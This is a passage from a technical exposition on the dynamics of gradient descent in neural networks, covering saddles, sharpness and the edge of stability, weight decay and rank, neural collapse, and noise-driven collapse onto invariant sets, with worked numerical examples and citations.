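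Adding noise shortens the delay. Du and colleagues compare gradient descent with a method that adds a small random displacement to the parameters whenever the gradient is small and enough steps have passed since the last displacement. In the example ½x² − ½y², after a displacement that puts |y| at around 10⁻³, |y| reaches 1 in about 73 steps, however close to the line the run was before. For the loss with d saddles, the number of steps then grows only polynomially with d.

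In simulations with d = 5 and d = 10, plain gradient descent spent longer at each successive saddle, by a roughly constant factor. Gradient descent with added noise spent about the same time at each one. Du and colleagues expect that stochastic gradient descent can also be exponentially slow in the worst case, unless its noise acts in every direction.

Du and colleagues built this loss specifically to produce a worst case. They placed its minima outside the cube from which the run starts, and they leave open whether the same delay can occur with minima inside it. They also point out that gradient descent avoids the delay on some other losses, such as the one for computing the square root of a matrix.

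### Critical points outside the theorem

At a critical point with no negative curvature, the surface W can fill the whole ball, so the proof gives no information. The simplest example is the loss θ³ near θ = 0. Its gradient, 3θ², and its curvature are both zero at 0, but 0 is not a minimum because the loss is lower for negative θ. With learning rate η = 0.1, a step sends θ to θ(1 − 0.3θ), so every run that starts between 0 and 10/3 converges to 0 without crossing it. If the starting point is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, half of all runs converge to this critical point, even though it is not a minimum.

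Such *non-strict saddles* also occur in linear networks with three or more layers. Suppose a network multiplies its input by three weights a, b and c, and has loss ½(abc − 1)². When all three weights are zero, every second derivative of the loss is zero, but the loss falls if the weights increase equally.

In this example, a different argument shows that the saddle attracts almost no starts, at least under *gradient flow*, the continuous motion that gradient descent approaches as its step size goes to zero. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² and b² − c² constant. Both are zero at the origin, so a run can converge there only if a² = b² = c² at the start, and such starts form a null set. The saddle of θ³ attracts a positive volume of starts, but other non-strict saddles need not, so we have to check each case separately.

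In *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021) studied the general case with squared error. They proved that differences like a² − b², which gradient descent does not keep exactly constant, stay bounded if the step sizes meet certain conditions. Gradient descent then converges to a critical point. With two weight matrices, that point is a global minimum for almost every initialization.

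With three or more matrices, Nguegnang and colleagues could prove only that, for almost every start, the product of the matrices converges to the best solution of some rank k. The theorem does not determine k, so in the three-weight example the product could converge to 0, which has rank zero, or 1, which has rank one. They conjecture that, under gradient flow, almost every start leads to the largest possible rank, but they could not prove this because the best solutions of lower rank may correspond to non-strict saddles.

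ReLU neurons can also get stuck on a set of parameters with positive volume. In the earlier network c + v·max{0, wx + u}, with training inputs that range from 0 to 1 inclusive, the neuron outputs zero on all of them if u and w + u are both negative. The gradients with respect to v, w and u are then zero, so training only ever changes c, and the neuron is called *dead*. If the initialisation draws w and u from independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, the neuron is dead from the start in three-eighths of runs.

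A dead neuron is consistent with the theorem about saddles. Once c has reached the mean of the desired outputs, no small change to the parameters lowers the loss, so the run is at a local minimum, though usually a poor one. The network then gives the same output for every input between 0 and 1. A property such as "different inputs give different outputs" therefore fails on a set of positive volume, which an argument about null sets cannot rule out. This problem is much less likely in a network with ten such neurons drawn independently, since all ten start dead in only about one run in 18,000.

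### Minima that are too sharp for the step size

Gradient descent can also fail to converge to a minimum if the step size η is too large for the curvature λ there. On the loss ½λθ², each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, so a run converges only if |1 − ηλ| is below 1, which requires λ to be below 2/η. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, illustrate this with the loss 20x² + y². Its largest curvature is 40, so gradient descent converges with η = 2/41 and diverges with η = 2/39.

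For a general loss, the stability of a minimum depends on its *sharpness*, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If the sharpness is above 2/η, the Jacobian of the step has an eigenvalue below −1. Small displacements in that direction grow and change sign at every step, so the surface W again has fewer dimensions than the whole space, and the proof for strict saddles applies. Ahn and colleagues conclude that only a null set of starting points converges to critical points with negative curvature or sharpness above 2/η. They assume that the step is non-singular, as it is for many networks at almost every step size, and that no Hessian eigenvalue at a critical point equals 1/η.

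In the two-weight network, the sharpness at a perfect solution is a² + b². With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20, which excludes solutions where either weight exceeds about 4.47 in absolute value. For example, a = 5, b = 0.2 is a perfect solution with sharpness 25.04. If a run starts close to it, at a = 5, b = 0.201, the error ab − 1 changes sign at each step and at first grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step. The loss rises from about 0.00001 to more than 8 in 18 steps. Meanwhile a shrinks, and after a few more steps the run settles near a = 3.6, b = 0.28, where the sharpness is about 13.

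The lowest sharpness of any perfect solution of this network is 2, at a = b = 1. When η is above 1, the threshold is below 2, so gradient descent converges to a critical point from almost no starting point. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar proved in 2024 that linear networks with squared error and at least two weight matrices always have a critical step size above which this happens.

Runs that cannot converge to a sharp minimum do not always diverge. Ahn and colleagues trained two networks with a single hidden neuron, one linear and one with tanh, starting from the weights 13 and 0.01 with η = 2/150. The linear network diverged, while the tanh network moved along the valley of minima until it reached one with sharpness close to 2/η. They also trained three larger networks on 5,000 images with η = 2/30. The linear one diverged, but the tanh and ReLU networks converged, in the sense that their loss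 fell over the long run. They suggest that activation functions such as tanh flatten the loss away from the minima, which stops the steps from growing without limit. In practice, a network's sharpness often hovers near 2/η during training.

The step size therefore restricts which minima gradient descent can reach, but it does not exclude exceptional sets in general. If some flat minima lie in an exceptional set, the theorem gives no reason to expect training to avoid them.

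### Stability with minibatches

With minibatches, the factor by which a step multiplies the distance from a minimum changes from batch to batch. Suppose there is one parameter and two equally likely batches whose losses have their minimum at the same point. With η = 0.1 and curvatures of 11 and 33, the factors are −0.1 and −2.3. Over a long run each batch appears about half the time, so two steps multiply the distance by about 0.23 on average, and stochastic gradient descent converges. Full-batch gradient descent uses the average curvature, 22, which is above the threshold of 20, so it moves away from the same minimum.

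With curvatures of 0 and 38, the reverse happens. The average is 19, so full-batch gradient descent converges, but the factors for the separate batches are 1 and −2.8, so stochastic gradient descent moves away from the minimum.

The average logarithm of the absolute factor decides the outcome in these examples. With many parameters, the factors become matrices and the corresponding growth rate is the *Lyapunov exponent*. As Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar report, Chemnitz and Engel (2024) proved that such exponents determine which global minima are stable under gradient descent and under its stochastic version, if the training steps are non-singular and the minima form a smooth surface. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar calculated the stable minima for a ReLU network with two weights. In one setting, the minima stable under stochastic gradient descent were only some of those stable under gradient descent.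 In another, with a larger step size and different data, no minimum was stable under both.

This is consistent with *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023), which proves that smaller batches can only lower the stability threshold, because that theorem concerns the average squared distance from the minimum over all possible runs. With curvatures of 11 and 33, this average grows by a factor of (0.1² + 2.3²)/2, or about 2.65, at each step, although almost every run converges. The growth comes from a few runs that draw the steeper batch many times in a row. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) applies the Lyapunov exponent to saddles, where a negative value means that gradient noise can pull training into the saddle.

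## How do the loss and weight decay draw parameters towards special sets?

With the loss ½λθ², the limit of training has no density because every start leads to the same point. In a linear regression with two weights, the limit also has no density, but it keeps some of the initial randomness. Suppose a model outputs w₁ + w₂ on its only training example, whose desired output is 1, so the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Both components of the gradient equal w₁ + w₂ − 1, so a gradient descent step changes the two weights by the same amount and keeps their difference the same. The step multiplies the distance of their sum from 1 by 1 − 2η, which is 0.8 when η = 0.1.

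A run that starts at (0.7, −0.1) converges to (0.9, 0.1), and the difference between the two parameters stays at 0.8. Their sum starts at 0.6, a distance of 0.4 from 1. After 100 steps this distance is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, and in exact arithmetic it never reaches zero.

Suppose we draw the two starting weights independently from a standard Gaussian distribution. After T steps, their sum has standard deviation √2 × 0.8ᵀ and their difference still has standard deviation √2, so the weights have a density on the plane. In the limit, they lie with probability one on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, which is a null set. The difference keeps its original spread along this line, so the probability of converging to any particular point on it, such as (0, 1), is zero.

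Whether a theorem about almost all parameters holds in this limit depends on how its exceptional set meets the line. If the theorem fails only where w₁ = 0, it still holds in the limit with probability one. But the matrix with rows (w₁ + w₂, 1) and (1, 1) has determinant w₁ + w₂ − 1, and for almost every start it is invertible after any finite number of steps but singular in the limit. After 100 steps of the run above, its condition number is about 5 × 10¹⁰. A proof that assumes only invertibility still applies then, but an error estimate based on the condition number is useless.

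### Surfaces of solutions

Larger networks with more parameters than training examples usually have a curved version of this line. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) considers n parameters and d training examples with one output each, where n is larger than d. Zero loss requires all d errors to be zero, which gives d equations in n unknowns and normally leaves n − d dimensions free.

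Cooper uses Sard's theorem, which implies that for almost every choice of target values, the derivative of a smooth map has full rank at every solution. With smooth activation functions and squared error, the zero-loss parameters therefore form a smooth surface of dimension n − d, after at most an arbitrarily small change to the target values. At a typical point of the surface, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero eigenvalues. The surface is nonempty if the last hidden layer of a feedforward network has at least d neurons with a smoothed ReLU activation; otherwise it may be empty. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) restates the theorem for b outputs per example, where the dimension is n − bd.

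The two-weight network shows why the desired outputs have to be generic. If the desired output is y, the zero-loss set is ab = y, which is a smooth curve for every y except zero. For y = 0 it consists of the two axes, which cross at the origin. These axes were our first example of an exceptional set, and when y = 0, training moves the weights towards them. For example, gradient flow from a = 2, b = 1 converges to a = √3, b = 0, although b is positive at every finite time.

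When the limit lies on a solution surface, we have to check again whether an exceptional set is negligible there. If the network has analytic activations and the exceptional set is the zero set of an analytic function q, one solution with non-zero q makes the set negligible on that solution's connected piece of the surface, as in the full parameter space. Near a solution whose d non-zero curvatures are all below 2/η, a run's limit depends smoothly on its starting point, as it does for the line. If the training step is also non-singular, only a null set of starting points converges to a null subset of these stable solutions.

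Null sets can also affect a run that never lands on them. Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*, study the regions where the derivative of the outputs with respect to the parameters loses rank. They note that gradient flow changes direction unpredictably when it meets such a region, while gradient descent almost surely jumps over it because the region is null. After the jump, gradient flow may no longer approximate gradient descent well, so a proof that follows the flow can fail for the descent.

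Cooper's theorem usually does not apply to language-model pretraining. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models on 20 or 140 tokens per parameter, so they had far more targets than parameters. Also, at any finite parameter setting, the model gives the single correct token a probability below one, so the cross-entropy loss is positive and there is no surface of zero-loss parameters for training to approach.

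### Balance between layers

In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the starting weights determine where training ends on the curve ab = 1. Under gradient flow, a² and b² change at the same rate, −2(ab − 1)ab, so a² − b² stays fixed. Starting from a = 2, b = 1, this difference is 3, and the flow converges to about a = 1.82, b = 0.55.

This conservation law holds because multiplying a by a constant and dividing b by it leaves the output unchanged. *Noether* (2021) derives conserved quantities from network symmetries like this one. For two consecutive matrices W₁ and W₂ of a linear network, the conserved quantity is W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂, where ᵀ exchanges rows and columns. The matrices are *balanced* if this quantity is zero. In the two-weight network, balance means |a| = |b|, which describes a pair of lines with no area. Gradient flow without weight decay stays on these lines if it starts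 there and never reaches them otherwise.

Gradient descent conserves balance only approximately, because each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². This agrees with *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026), which reports that a finite step can introduce an imbalance of order η². With η = 0.1, the run from a = 2, b = 1 lowers a² − b² only from 3 to about 2.96.

The change is much larger when a run starts near a minimum that is too sharp for the step size. In the earlier run from a = 5, b = 0.201, the growing oscillations reduced a² − b² from about 25 to about 13. On the curve ab = 1, the sharpness a² + b² equals √((a² − b²)² + 4), so a flatter solution is also more balanced. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves that the balanced minimum is the flattest for deep linear networks. Large steps therefore draw weights towards balance, but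 the pull can end once the sharpness is below 2/η.

If we add weight decay, ½γ(a² + b²), to the loss, a² − b² changes at the rate −2γ(a² − b²) under gradient flow, so the imbalance shrinks as e^(−2γt). *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves the same law for matrices that are multiplied together in networks of any layout. In gradient descent, each step multiplies a² − b² by (1 − ηγ)² − η²(ab − 1)². With η = γ = 0.1 and the same start, the imbalance is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ after 1,000 steps. It is exactly zero only if some earlier step began with |ab − 1| = 9.9, which happens for a null set of starting points.

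Weight decay restricts the limit to a far more special set than the line in the regression example. For γ = 0.1, the only minima are a = b = √0.9 and a = b = −√0.9. Almost every convergent run ends at one of these points, and the random start determines only which one. A theorem that fails at both points therefore fails in the limit with probability one, whatever initialisation law we choose.

With matrices, some randomness remains. If a model uses two matrices A and B only through their product ABᵀ, we can rotate both by the same orthogonal matrix without changing the output or the penalty, so the limit can be spread over these rotations. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that, for any differentiable loss of the product with weight decay added, every stationary point satisfies AᵀA = BᵀB.

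Attention layers have this form, because they multiply a query matrix by a key matrix and a value matrix by a projection matrix. Kobayashi and colleagues found that most corresponding rows of the query and key matrices in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had nearly equal norms, as balance requires. Under AdamW, the usual optimiser, the imbalance does not follow the exact exponential law, but in a small transformer trained with AdamW it still vanished, and faster with stronger decay. These parameters move towards the balanced set and can come close to it without lying on it.

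Balance can invalidate theorems about the individual matrices, such as a claim that A and B almost surely have different norms. It does not by itself invalidate theorems about what a network computes, because any product ABᵀ has a balanced factorisation, so restricting the factors to balanced pairs excludes no function.

### Why weight decay lowers rank

For any two weights a and b, ½(a² + b²) is at least |ab|, with equality when |a| = |b|. Once the weights are balanced in this way, a penalty of ½γ(a² + b²) therefore equals γ|ab|, an L1 penalty on the product. If the rest of the loss is ½(ab − s)² for a positive target s, the best product is s − γ when s > γ, and exactly zero otherwise.

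For matrices, the same inequality turns weight decay on A and B into a penalty on the sum of the singular values of ABᵀ. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this with two 5×5 matrices whose product had to match a target D with singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The singular values of the trained product fell in proportion to the decay strength until they reached zero. For the loss ½‖ABᵀ − D‖² with decay strength 0.5, the formula gives singular values of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so the product has rank three instead of five. Training a single matrix with the same decay would divide every singular value by 1.5 and leave the rank at five.

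The zeros appear only in the limit. Under gradient flow, a singular value with target s below γ shrinks roughly as e^(−2(γ − s)t), so it stays positive at every finite time. Rank can also drop in the limit without weight decay. Nguegnang and colleagues recall that if a linear network starts balanced, gradient flow keeps the rank of the product of its weight matrices constant at every finite time, but the limit may have lower rank.

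Another mechanism affects single weight matrices in nonlinear networks. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one training example is a matrix of rank at most one, so a batch of B examples adds a matrix of rank at most B. Weight decay shrinks the contributions of earlier steps. After n further steps, the weight matrix is the sum of a heavily shrunken copy of the old matrix and a matrix of updates with rank at most nB.

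Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, turn this into a bound. If the norm of a fully connected layer's matrix settles down, then after enough steps the normalised matrix is within ε of one with rank at most

B ln(2/ε)/(2ηγ).

Here the penalty is γ times the sum of squared weights, without the factor ½. The bound does not depend on the network's width, but it can be large. One of their experiments used batches of 6, a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.008. With ε = 0.001, the bound on the rank is about 28,500, which is more than the maximum possible rank of most layers.

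Their measurements are stronger evidence than the bound. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers for 500 epochs (passes through the data) and counted the singular values above a thousandth of the largest. Smaller batches, larger steps and stronger weight decay all lowered this count, and the effect needed weight decay. In *Towards Better Generalization*, Chen, Yi and Yang (2024) prove the sharper result that, after sufficient training with stochastic gradient descent and weight decay, a weight matrix in a ReLU network has approximately rank two. Both results are about approximate rank, so the matrices can still have full rank.

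Neither theorem applies directly to language models. AdamW divides each entry of an update by a different number, so the update loses the gradient's low rank. Batches are also large, and each token position in a batch can add one to the gradient's rank.

Tests on language models have given mixed results. Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million parameters and varied the weight decay in the attention layers. They measured a pseudo-rank, the fraction of singular values needed to make up 95 per cent of their sum. A decay strength of 0.1, which is common in large models, gave a noticeably lower pseudo-rank than no decay.

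Han and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on OLMo-2 models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. With weight decay of 0.1, the attention matrices stayed close to full rank. Decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely affected the value-projection product. In Llama-2 models, the value-projection product kept its rank up to a decay strength of about 1.0, beyond which both its rank and the model's performance collapsed. The two studies used different models, data and run lengths, any of which could explain why their results differ at the default strength.

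The default weight decay may also change. Han and colleagues found that models pretrained with more decay did better after fine-tuning, even when their pretraining loss was worse. Among the values they tried, 1.0 worked best for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.3 for the one trained on 140. If developers adopt these higher values, query-key products will move closer to matrices of lower rank. Injectivity proofs that depend only on exact rank would still hold after a finite run, but estimates that divide by a small singular value would get worse.

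### Comparing trained matrices with random ones

A pseudo-rank is hard to interpret without knowing its value for an untrained matrix. For a large n×n matrix with independent random entries of mean zero and variance 1/n, random-matrix theory predicts that the *spectrum*, or distribution of singular values, has density √(4 − x²)/π between 0 and 2. Such a matrix has a pseudo-rank of only about 0.77, even though it is invertible with probability one if its entries are Gaussian.

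Attention heads have a higher baseline because their query and key matrices are long and thin. If each matrix has 128 random rows of length 2,048, its singular values all lie within about 25 per cent of a common value. The 128 non-zero singular values of the product then differ by a factor of at most about 2.8, and at least 91 per cent of them are needed to make up 95 per cent of the sum. An untrained head would therefore also have the nearly full rank that Han and colleagues measured at the default decay.

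Training may still have made these matrices non-random, because a few strong directions barely affect the pseudo-rank. Suppose training adds a rank-one matrix of strength θ to the random n×n matrix. If θ is at most 1, the largest singular value stays near 2 and the addition is invisible in the spectrum. If θ is larger, one singular value separates from the rest, at about θ + 1/θ. With n = 4,096 and θ = 10, this outlier is at 10.1, far above the others, but it makes up only about 0.3 per cent of the sum of the singular values, so the pseudo-rank hardly changes.

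Weight decay also removes most of the original random matrix. In a run of 100,000 steps with a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and decay of 0.1, AdamW shrinks the contribution of the initial weights to about 5 per cent of its original size. If the rest of the spectrum still looks random at the end of training, most of that randomness must come from the accumulated updates.

A spectrum that departs from the random-matrix prediction invalidates probability estimates that assume independent entries. For example, Edelman's formula gives the typical distance from a Gaussian matrix to the nearest singular matrix, but a trained matrix may not be equally far from one. The departure does not imply that the matrix lies in any particular null set.

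### Neural collapse

Training can draw together an image classifier's internal states for different inputs. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks across three architectures and seven standard image datasets. They trained each network for 300 or 350 epochs, well past the point where it classified almost every training image correctly.

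In the last layer before classification, the states of images from the same class approached their common mean. Measured from the overall mean, the class means approached equal lengths and the largest possible equal angles between them. For C classes the cosine of that angle is −1/(C − 1), so the means of ten classes are about 96 degrees apart. The weight vectors that score the classes aligned with these means, and the network increasingly chose the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues call this pattern *neural collapse*.

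We can use a simplified model to see why the states within a class come together. In this model, we choose each image's last-layer state freely but penalize its squared length. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the state, so replacing all the states in a class with their mean cannot increase the average loss. The replacement also lowers the penalty unless the states were already equal. So wherever the loss plus the penalty is at a minimum, all images in a class have the same state.

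Two training images of the same class would then have the same state in the limit. In the measurements, networks moved towards this arrangement over hundreds of epochs and came near it, but did not reach it exactly. Any guarantee that depends on the distance between the states of two such images weakens as training continues, even if the states never coincide.

The same could happen to prompts in a language model. *Label smoothing* replaces a target that gives the correct token probability 1 with one that gives it, for example, 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other tokens. Two training prompts with the same next token then have identical targets. The loss reaches its minimum only if the model gives both prompts exactly these probabilities, so their score vectors can differ only by a constant added to every score. For almost every output matrix with many more tokens than coordinates,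 the two final states must then be equal. Every parameter setting that fits such targets perfectly therefore has a collision or an exceptional output matrix. Under the assumptions of the injectivity theorem, however, gradient descent produces no collision after any finite number of steps.

Real language models appear to be far from this arrangement. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) measured states in 14 GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and grouped positions in Wikipedia text by the token that came next. Full collapse would leave no variance within the groups. In 13 of the models, 79 to 91 per cent of the variance was within groups. In GPT-2 XL, an outlier with nearly parallel group means, it was 69 per cent.

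Abrahao's explanation for this is that states have to carry information about the context. If the choice between two cities as the next word depends on the preceding text, the model needs different states for different texts. Abrahao proves that, for categories of two tokens, the spread of the states must be at least proportional to how much information the context gives about the choice, and conjectures that this extends to larger categories. Collapse also did not increase steadily with longer training. In Pythia, the share of variance between broad categories of tokens peaked at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand steps, fell to 5 to 7 per cent, and later partly recovered in four of six model sizes.

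The paper also corrects a common measurement, including the author's own earlier use of it. If K vectors have equal lengths and their mean is zero, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(K − 1) however they are arranged, so an average near this value is no evidence of collapse. The image experiments do not have this weakness, since Papyan and colleagues also found that the angles between different pairs of classes became equal.

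### The edge of stability

The step size η also selects a special set, defined by curvature. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) measured the sharpness, a measure of curvature, of image classifiers during training with full-batch gradient descent. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. The paper reports this for several architectures and many step sizes.

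Parameters with a sharpness of exactly 2/η normally form a null set, but the runs stay near it. When the sharpness rises above 2/η, the runs oscillate, and large oscillations push the sharpness back down. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) averages out these oscillations and describes the smoothed path, called the *central flow*, as a gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

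In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), the central flow stays exactly at the threshold in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, while several other smoothed descriptions fluctuate around the threshold. The central flow therefore lies on the special set, and the actual parameters oscillate near it. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent, assuming a loss of the form g + εh, where g creates a valley, h drives slow motion along it, and ε goes to zero.

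Not every run reaches the edge of stability. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective step size allows an increase.

The density proof for finite runs still holds at the edge of stability, because a step flattens small regions only where a curvature equals 1/η, and the edge is at 2/η. A run whose sharpness rises from below 1/η to 2/η must cross the set where this flattening occurs, but gradient descent almost surely steps over it without landing on it. However, proofs about long-run stability that require the sharpness to be strictly above or below 2/η do not apply at exactly 2/η, where the Hessian alone cannot determine whether small displacements eventually grow or shrink.

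Several 2026 papers look for the same behaviour in language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) uses a substitute for the sharpness that takes less compute, because computing the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian takes too much at this scale. It reports the rise in sharpness and the edge of stability in OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) also reports that the edge of stability is widespread in its experiments, and examines how it depends on the batch size and step size.

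The relevant boundary depends on the optimiser. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies Muon, an optimiser that makes the singular values of each matrix update roughly equal, in models with 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion parameters. In the 130-million-parameter model, one measure of curvature stayed near 2ρ/η, where ρ is a factor estimated during training. Another measure, generalised sharpness, was much larger and approached 2/η while the step size was constant. With momentum, successive updates had a median cosine similarity of 0.712, so they mostly pointed in similar directions instead of reversing at each step.

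These boundaries restrict the curvature of the loss, and a network can satisfy them without having equal embeddings, singular weight matrices or colliding prompts. Evidence that language models train near the edge of stability is therefore no reason to expect a violation of the injectivity theorem.

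## How do symmetry and gradient noise draw parameters towards special sets?

Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. This symmetry creates a null set that training cannot leave. Let u and v be the lists of weights attached to the two neurons, and let ℓ(u, v) be the loss on one training example. By symmetry, ℓ(u, v) = ℓ(v, u). Wherever u = v, the gradient with respect to u therefore equals the gradient with respect to v, so a training step changes both lists by the same amount and the neurons stay identical. This is true for each example separately, so it holds for every batch and every step size.

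In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) call a set *invariant* if training that starts in it never leaves, whatever the batches and step size. They argue that the noise from random batches can also pull parameters towards such sets from outside.

### Identical neurons and vanished neurons

Besides identical neurons, Chen and colleagues study vanished neurons, whose incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. If the activation function is zero at zero, as with tanh, ReLU and GELU, a vanished neuron outputs zero. The gradient for each outgoing weight is proportional to that output, and every term in the gradients for the incoming weights and bias has an outgoing weight as a factor. All these gradients are therefore zero, so the neuron's parameters stay at zero during training.

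A fully connected network with m weight matrices and k neurons in each of its m − 1 hidden layers has (m − 1)k invariant sets on which a particular neuron has vanished and (m − 1)k(k − 1)/2 on which a particular pair of neurons in the same layer is identical. With four weight matrices and 512 neurons per layer, there are 1,536 sets of the first kind and 392,448 of the second. Each set and their union have measure zero, so a random start followed by finitely many non-singular steps has probability zero of ending in any of them.

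*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) derives such sets from reflection symmetries of the loss. Suppose the loss ℓ on every example is the same at any point and its mirror image. For a point w on the mirror and a direction n perpendicular to it, ℓ(w + sn) = ℓ(w − sn) for every s, so the slope in the direction n is zero at s = 0. The gradient at w therefore points along the mirror, and training that reaches the mirror stays on it. Swapping two neurons is one such reflection, and its mirror is the set where the two neurons have the same weights.

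Attention layers have a reflection symmetry for every direction in the space that the query and key matrices share, because flipping that direction in both matrices leaves their product unchanged. On the mirror, where the reflection leaves the parameters unchanged, both matrices are zero along that direction and have lower rank. Gradient descent cannot then restore the direction.

### Why proportional noise pulls towards zero

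In the simplest case, only one direction leads away from an invariant set. Let θ be the distance from the set in that direction. On the set, every batch's gradient in this direction is zero. Close to the set, each batch's gradient in this direction is roughly proportional to θ, and so is the gradient's random variation between batches.

Such noise draws θ towards zero for the same reason that minibatches can stabilise a minimum. Whether θ shrinks or grows over a long run depends on the average logarithm of the factor by which each step multiplies it, and noise lowers this average.

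Chen and colleagues use a continuous version of this process,

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB,

where μ is the average growth rate, ζ is the strength of the noise, and dB is a random Gaussian increment with mean zero and variance dt. Since log(1 + x) is about x − x²/2 for small x, the noise changes log θ by −ζ²/2 per unit of time on average. The total drift of log θ is therefore μ − ζ²/2, and θ tends to zero if μ is below ζ²/2, even when μ is positive. If μ = 0, the chance that θ ever reaches 100 times its starting value is 1 in 100.

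The loss ¼(θ² − μ)², with μ positive, has minima at √μ and −√μ and a local maximum at 0. Without noise, training moves away from 0 and settles at a minimum. If the noise is again ζθ dB and μ is above ζ²/2, the distribution of θ settles down to a density proportional to

|θ|^(2μ/ζ² − 2) e^(−θ²/ζ²).

(The paper prints a different exponent, but its threshold is correct.) With μ = 1.5 and ζ = 1, this density peaks at ±0.71, much closer to zero than the minima at ±1.22. When μ is at most ζ²/2, the exponent of |θ| is −1 or lower, and the area under the curve near zero is infinite. No such density can then exist, and the distribution collapses onto 0, where the loss has its local maximum. For μ = 1.5, this happens once ζ reaches √3, or about 1.73. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the share of runs that ended within 10⁻¹⁵ of zero rose suddenly near that value.

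The collapse happens only in the limit, because at any finite time log θ is finite and so θ is not zero. On a computer, however, two neurons can come so close that all their weights round to the same numbers. They are then identical, and they stay identical if the software performs the same operations in the same order for both.

### How noise can reverse saddle avoidance

The two-weight network, with output abx, has a single linear neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b. At the origin both weights are zero, so the neuron has vanished. Suppose the input is always 1, and the label is 9 half the time and −7 the other half. The mean label is 1, so the average loss is ½(ab − 1)² plus a constant, and the origin is a strict saddle as before.

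Close to the origin, a step with η = 0.1 and label y multiplies a + b by about 1 + 0.1y and a − b by about 1 − 0.1y. Full-batch gradient descent uses the mean label, so each step multiplies a + b by about 1.1 and moves the parameters away from the origin. Stochastic gradient descent uses one label at a time. One label multiplies a + b by about 1.9 and a − b by about 0.1, and the other multiplies them by about 0.3 and 1.7. After one step with each label, a + b has been multiplied by about 0.57 and a − b by about 0.17. Both shrink, so stochastic gradient descent will probably converge to the origin if it comes close enough.

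This is consistent with the theorem that gradient descent almost surely avoids strict saddles, which assumes the same map at every step. Under that assumption, the starting points that lead to the saddle lie on a surface with zero volume. When the labels are random, the map changes between steps, and almost every sequence of labels sends a ball of starting points to the origin, though the size of the ball depends on the sequence.

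Noise can also help training escape from a saddle, but only if it acts at the saddle. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, note that proofs of escape require suitable random noise. In the two-weight network, the gradient at the origin is zero for both labels, so there is no noise there. Adding a little independent noise to every gradient keeps training from getting stuck at the origin. Ziyin added such noise to a linear regression with two multiplied weights for each input. Without it, the regression lost more and more weights as it trained on a series of tasks. With the noise, it lost no more weights than an ordinary regression.

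Smaller steps also remove the trap. For these two labels, a + b shrinks over a typical pair of steps only if (1 + 9η)(1 − 7η) is below 1, which requires η above 2/63, or about 0.032. Ziyin's approximate formula, which compares the average curvature with the average squared curvature, gives a threshold of 2/65. The noise therefore matters most when steps are large, batches are small or labels are unreliable.

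### Noise in many directions

Two real neurons can differ in hundreds of weights, so there are many directions leading away from the set where they are equal. If independent noise of equal strength acts in k such directions, it adds (k − 2)ζ²/2 to the drift of the logarithm of the distance. This term is −ζ²/2 for one direction, as before, and zero for two. For more than two it is positive, so the noise pushes the neurons apart. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, also conclude that noise that is equal in all directions can trap parameters by itself only if a single direction leads away from the set. Otherwise weight decay or the average gradient has to pull them in.

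Batch noise is rarely equal in all directions. If each batch only stretches or shrinks the whole difference between two neurons, the drift is −ζ²/2 regardless of how many weights they have. Whether noise brings a particular pair together therefore depends on how the noise varies with direction, and the one-dimensional formula is not enough to determine the outcome for a large network.

### Merged neurons in image classifiers

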